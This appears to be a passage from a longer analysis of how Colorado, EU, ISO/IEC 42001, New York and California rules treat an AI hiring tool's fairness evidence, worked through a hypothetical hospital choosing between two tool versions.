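The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the repealed duty to write impact assessments with a duty to inform the people affected. From 1 January 2027, it covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other listed opportunities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), published in May, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start. When such a decision goes against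 someone, the deployer has 30 days to provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the tool's role in it;
- a simple way to request the tool's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

The law exempts hospitals from most of its duties, but not when they hire staff. A Colorado hospital that used version B on the same 1,000 applicants would have to send a notice to the 734 people the tool left off the shortlist.

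None of the five records explains any of those 734 decisions. The decision they do explain concerns men and women as groups, while a rejected woman needs to know about her own application. This gap would be serious under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which requires a notice to state the principal reasons for the outcome. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal standards would not. The notice must also disclose any score the outcome was based on. A deployer that cannot accurately explain how the tool influenced the decision would not comply. The hospital would therefore have to record the reasons for each result when the tool produces it, since a later version might give different ones.

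The department revised the draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the revised draft presumes material influence whenever a decision-maker reviewed the tool's output and the outcome was consistent with it. A recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently would also trigger the presumption. Employers could rebut it with evidence from the time, such as a record of what else the recruiter examined, so they would have a reason to keep such records.

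The notices could help a fairness auditor. If a career break were a principal reason in 120 of the 302 women's notices (40%) and 43 of the 432 men's (10%), the auditor would know which input to investigate, even without access to the model. For three years, deployers must keep the records needed to show compliance, which would probably include copies of the notices.

Colorado no longer requires employers to assess an AI tool's impact, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* suggests that companies may keep testing their tools. In discrimination cases, the new law divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation, and it generally voids contracts that shift this liability. Dated test results could help either party show that it took care.

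Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each missing notice counted as one violation, 734 of them could cost an employer $14.7 million. But until 2030, employers will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it was knowing or repeated.

### Version B on two routes

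Suppose the hospital's compliance officer does the EU self-assessment before version B goes into use. The officer checks the hospital's files against the Act and confirms that the development process and monitoring plan match the technical documentation.

For ISO/IEC 42001, suppose that an outside certifier visits in June and happens to include the hiring tool in its sample. The auditor compares what the hospital does with the standard and with the hospital's own policies. The two assessors would probably treat the same facts differently:

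| Fact | EU self-assessor | ISO/IEC 42001 auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital preferred equal chances to equal precision | Accepts it if the file gives the reasons and the drawback | Accepts it if it fits the hospital's policy |
| The developers tested version B on 1,000 applications | Questions whether those applicants resemble future ones | Accepts it if the developers followed the test plan |
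| Recruiters judged who was qualified | Questions whether their judgements were biased | Probably ignores it |
| Nobody searched for a better version | Questions it | Ignores it, unless the hospital's procedures require a search |
| The policy sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 | Ignores the number, because the Act sets none | Questions whether the hospital enforces it |
| The director approved version B on 3 March | Accepts it as evidence of who is responsible | Accepts it, then compares it with the log |
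| The live log lists version A | Cannot know this before launch | Questions it and records a failure |

The self-assessor has more reason to examine the substance of the choice. The Act requires data that are sufficiently representative of the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and appropriate measures to prevent and reduce bias. It does not expressly require a search for a less discriminatory model, but a provider that never looked for one will find it harder to argue that its measures were appropriate. The officer also works for the hospital, which wants to use the tool, so nobody independent checks how hard those questions were.

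The independent certifier arrives after launch and can then discover that version A is still screening applicants. The hospital would have to fix the fault and correct its quarterly report. But the auditor could close the finding once version B was running, without considering whether that version's lower precision for women was acceptable.

With either route, the hospital must still complete its own impact assessment under Article 27 because it is a deployer. The self-assessor can use that assessment to identify risks, but not as proof that the tool meets the Act's technical requirements.

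### Different definitions and groups

The hospital compared applicants only by sex, so its test results supply two of the 23 impact ratios in a full New York audit. It could calculate the other 21 later only if it had also recorded applicants' race or ethnicity in the city's categories.

The rules also differ in which uses of a tool they cover. California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only if the tool substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's test is broader because the output need only be a more than minimal factor in the outcome.

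| How the employer uses the score | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects applicants automatically | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiters weigh the score equally with experience, review the application and can overrule the tool | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

To show what a notice should describe, Colorado's August draft even uses the example of an employer that gives equal weight to an automated score and its interviewers' scores. An employer that concluded New York's law did not apply to it could therefore make an expensive mistake by assuming the same about Colorado's.

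A record can also be more useful in one state than in another. Version B's test results do not belong in a Colorado notice. In California, employers normally have to offer applicants a way to opt out of the tool or appeal to a person. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this requirement does not apply if the employer uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer claiming this exception would need evidence much like the hospital's.

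### Evidence that the hospital cannot share or does not hold

Article 4a of the AI Act prevents other parties from accessing data on ethnicity, so a certifier may receive only counts. The hospital can reuse these counts in several audits, but nobody outside the hospital can fully check them.

Vendors also protect trade secrets. In Colorado, a developer that withholds information its customer needs for the notices must tell the customer. Under the August draft, the developer must also cite its legal authority for withholding the information and find another way to supply enough of it. A company that builds another firm's covered tool into its own product must, under the same draft, make reasonable efforts to obtain that firm's documents, and pass them on to its customers.

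In the EU, the amended Article 25 gives the hospital more help. When a new organisation becomes the provider, the original provider must cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and allowing targeted access for testing, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the suppliers of the models, tools and services they build in. These agreements must cover the information and assistance the providers need to comply. Certain open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not.

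The vendor of version A would therefore have to help the hospital document version B. But if the vendor never recorded the sex of the people in its training data, the hospital cannot find out from the vendor's files whether women were underrepresented. Before signing the contract, a buyer should ask for such records, the version history and the right to rerun old applications.

### Results that age

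A test result describes particular applicants at a particular time. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification, distinguishes the conditions for which developers intended a system from those in which it currently operates. Both sets of conditions include the target population. If the hospital tested version B on applications for nursing jobs and now uses it to hire accountants, an auditor with records of both populations can see that the old result no longer applies.

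The rules also set different time limits. A New York audit is valid for one year and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally for three. The EU self-assessment has no fixed expiry date, and a Colorado notice covers a single decision.

Old results can also become impossible to check. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but automatically generated logs generally only have to be kept for at least six months. If the hospital deleted its logs after six months, the selection rate of 24.5% could remain in its file for more than nine years after anyone could last recalculate it. Keeping anonymous counts for each version and month would let later auditors redo at least the basic calculations.

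### When does a changed system need a new assessment?

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. CEN's draft European standard *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) restates the Act's definition, under which a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) adds that changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

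| Change after launch | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Unplanned retraining widens the gap in true positive rates from less than one percentage point to eight | Probably, because it may affect compliance |
| The tool keeps learning within limits set out in the first assessment | No |
| The hospital starts using the tool to choose staff for promotion, which was not part of its purpose | Yes |
| Recruiters raise the cut-off score within the range that the instructions allow | Probably not |
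| More applicants have career breaks, but nobody changes the tool | No |

The last case is a gap in Article 43(4), since fairness drift can make an unchanged tool less fair. The provider would have to detect the drift through its monitoring under Article 72 and correct the tool if it no longer complied. That correction might itself be a substantial modification.

The definition could also discourage deployers from reducing bias. Version B improves on version A in true positive rates, but the definition covers changes that "affect" compliance, and it is unclear whether that includes improvements. A hospital that corrects a vendor's tool therefore risks taking on all the duties of a provider, which it could avoid by leaving version A alone. The vendor can reduce this risk by planning for such corrections in its first assessment and describing how customers may make them.

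Colorado's threshold is lower than the EU's, and the duty it triggers is lighter. A developer must notify deployers of any update that it knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's output or performance for its intended use. A planned retraining could therefore require a notice in Colorado but no new assessment in the EU.

### What accreditation bodies could add

Accreditation bodies could go further than ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, and require certifiers to show that their auditors can judge fairness decisions. This is a proposal.

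An accreditation body could test auditors on an invented file with planted errors. In the hospital's file, these might be an approval for one version and a log for another, an impact ratio copied from the developers' tests, and a limit the team set after seeing the results. Auditors who only checked that each document existed would miss all of them. The accreditation body could also require the certifier to recalculate at least one reported figure from the original records, and to list on the certificate the fairness decisions it examined.

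Such a test would check whether certifiers can recognise an unsupported reason or a misused number, without making them the judges of how much inequality is acceptable. It would also raise the cost of certification, and accreditation bodies would first need assessors who could mark the answers.

### One body of evidence, or several?

A single shared body of evidence would save money, especially for small vendors, and make it harder to give different assessors different accounts. Lawmakers and standards bodies are already moving in this direction. The EU lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and CEN's draft has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The annex helps an organisation file its documents, but one record may not satisfy both standards, partly because they define risk differently.

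An error can pass through every check if all the assessors rely on the same summary. If four assessors examine the original records independently, and each has a 70% chance of noticing an error, all four will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴, or 0.8%). If they all read a summary that hides the error instead, they will all miss it however careful they are. The hospital's quarterly report is such a summary. It gives the live impact ratio as 0.875, but the ratio calculated from the log is 0.70.

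The hospital can keep most of the savings by sharing original records instead of conclusions. ISO/IEC's technical specification adopts an existing definition of an authoritative record as one that is authentic, reliable, intact and usable. The director's approval is authentic, but it is reliable evidence only of the director's decision, not of which version is running. Each shared figure should therefore come with its source, date and the version it applies to, and each assessor should recalculate the most important figures.

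Recalculation does not help if the original records are wrong. If the recruiters who judged the 1,000 applicants were biased against women, some qualified women are missing from the count of 160, and every assessor who uses that count will get the wrong true positive rate. New York's impact ratio avoids this problem because it does not depend on who was qualified. The differences between the rules make evidence harder to reuse, but they also mean that an error made under one definition may be noticed under another.
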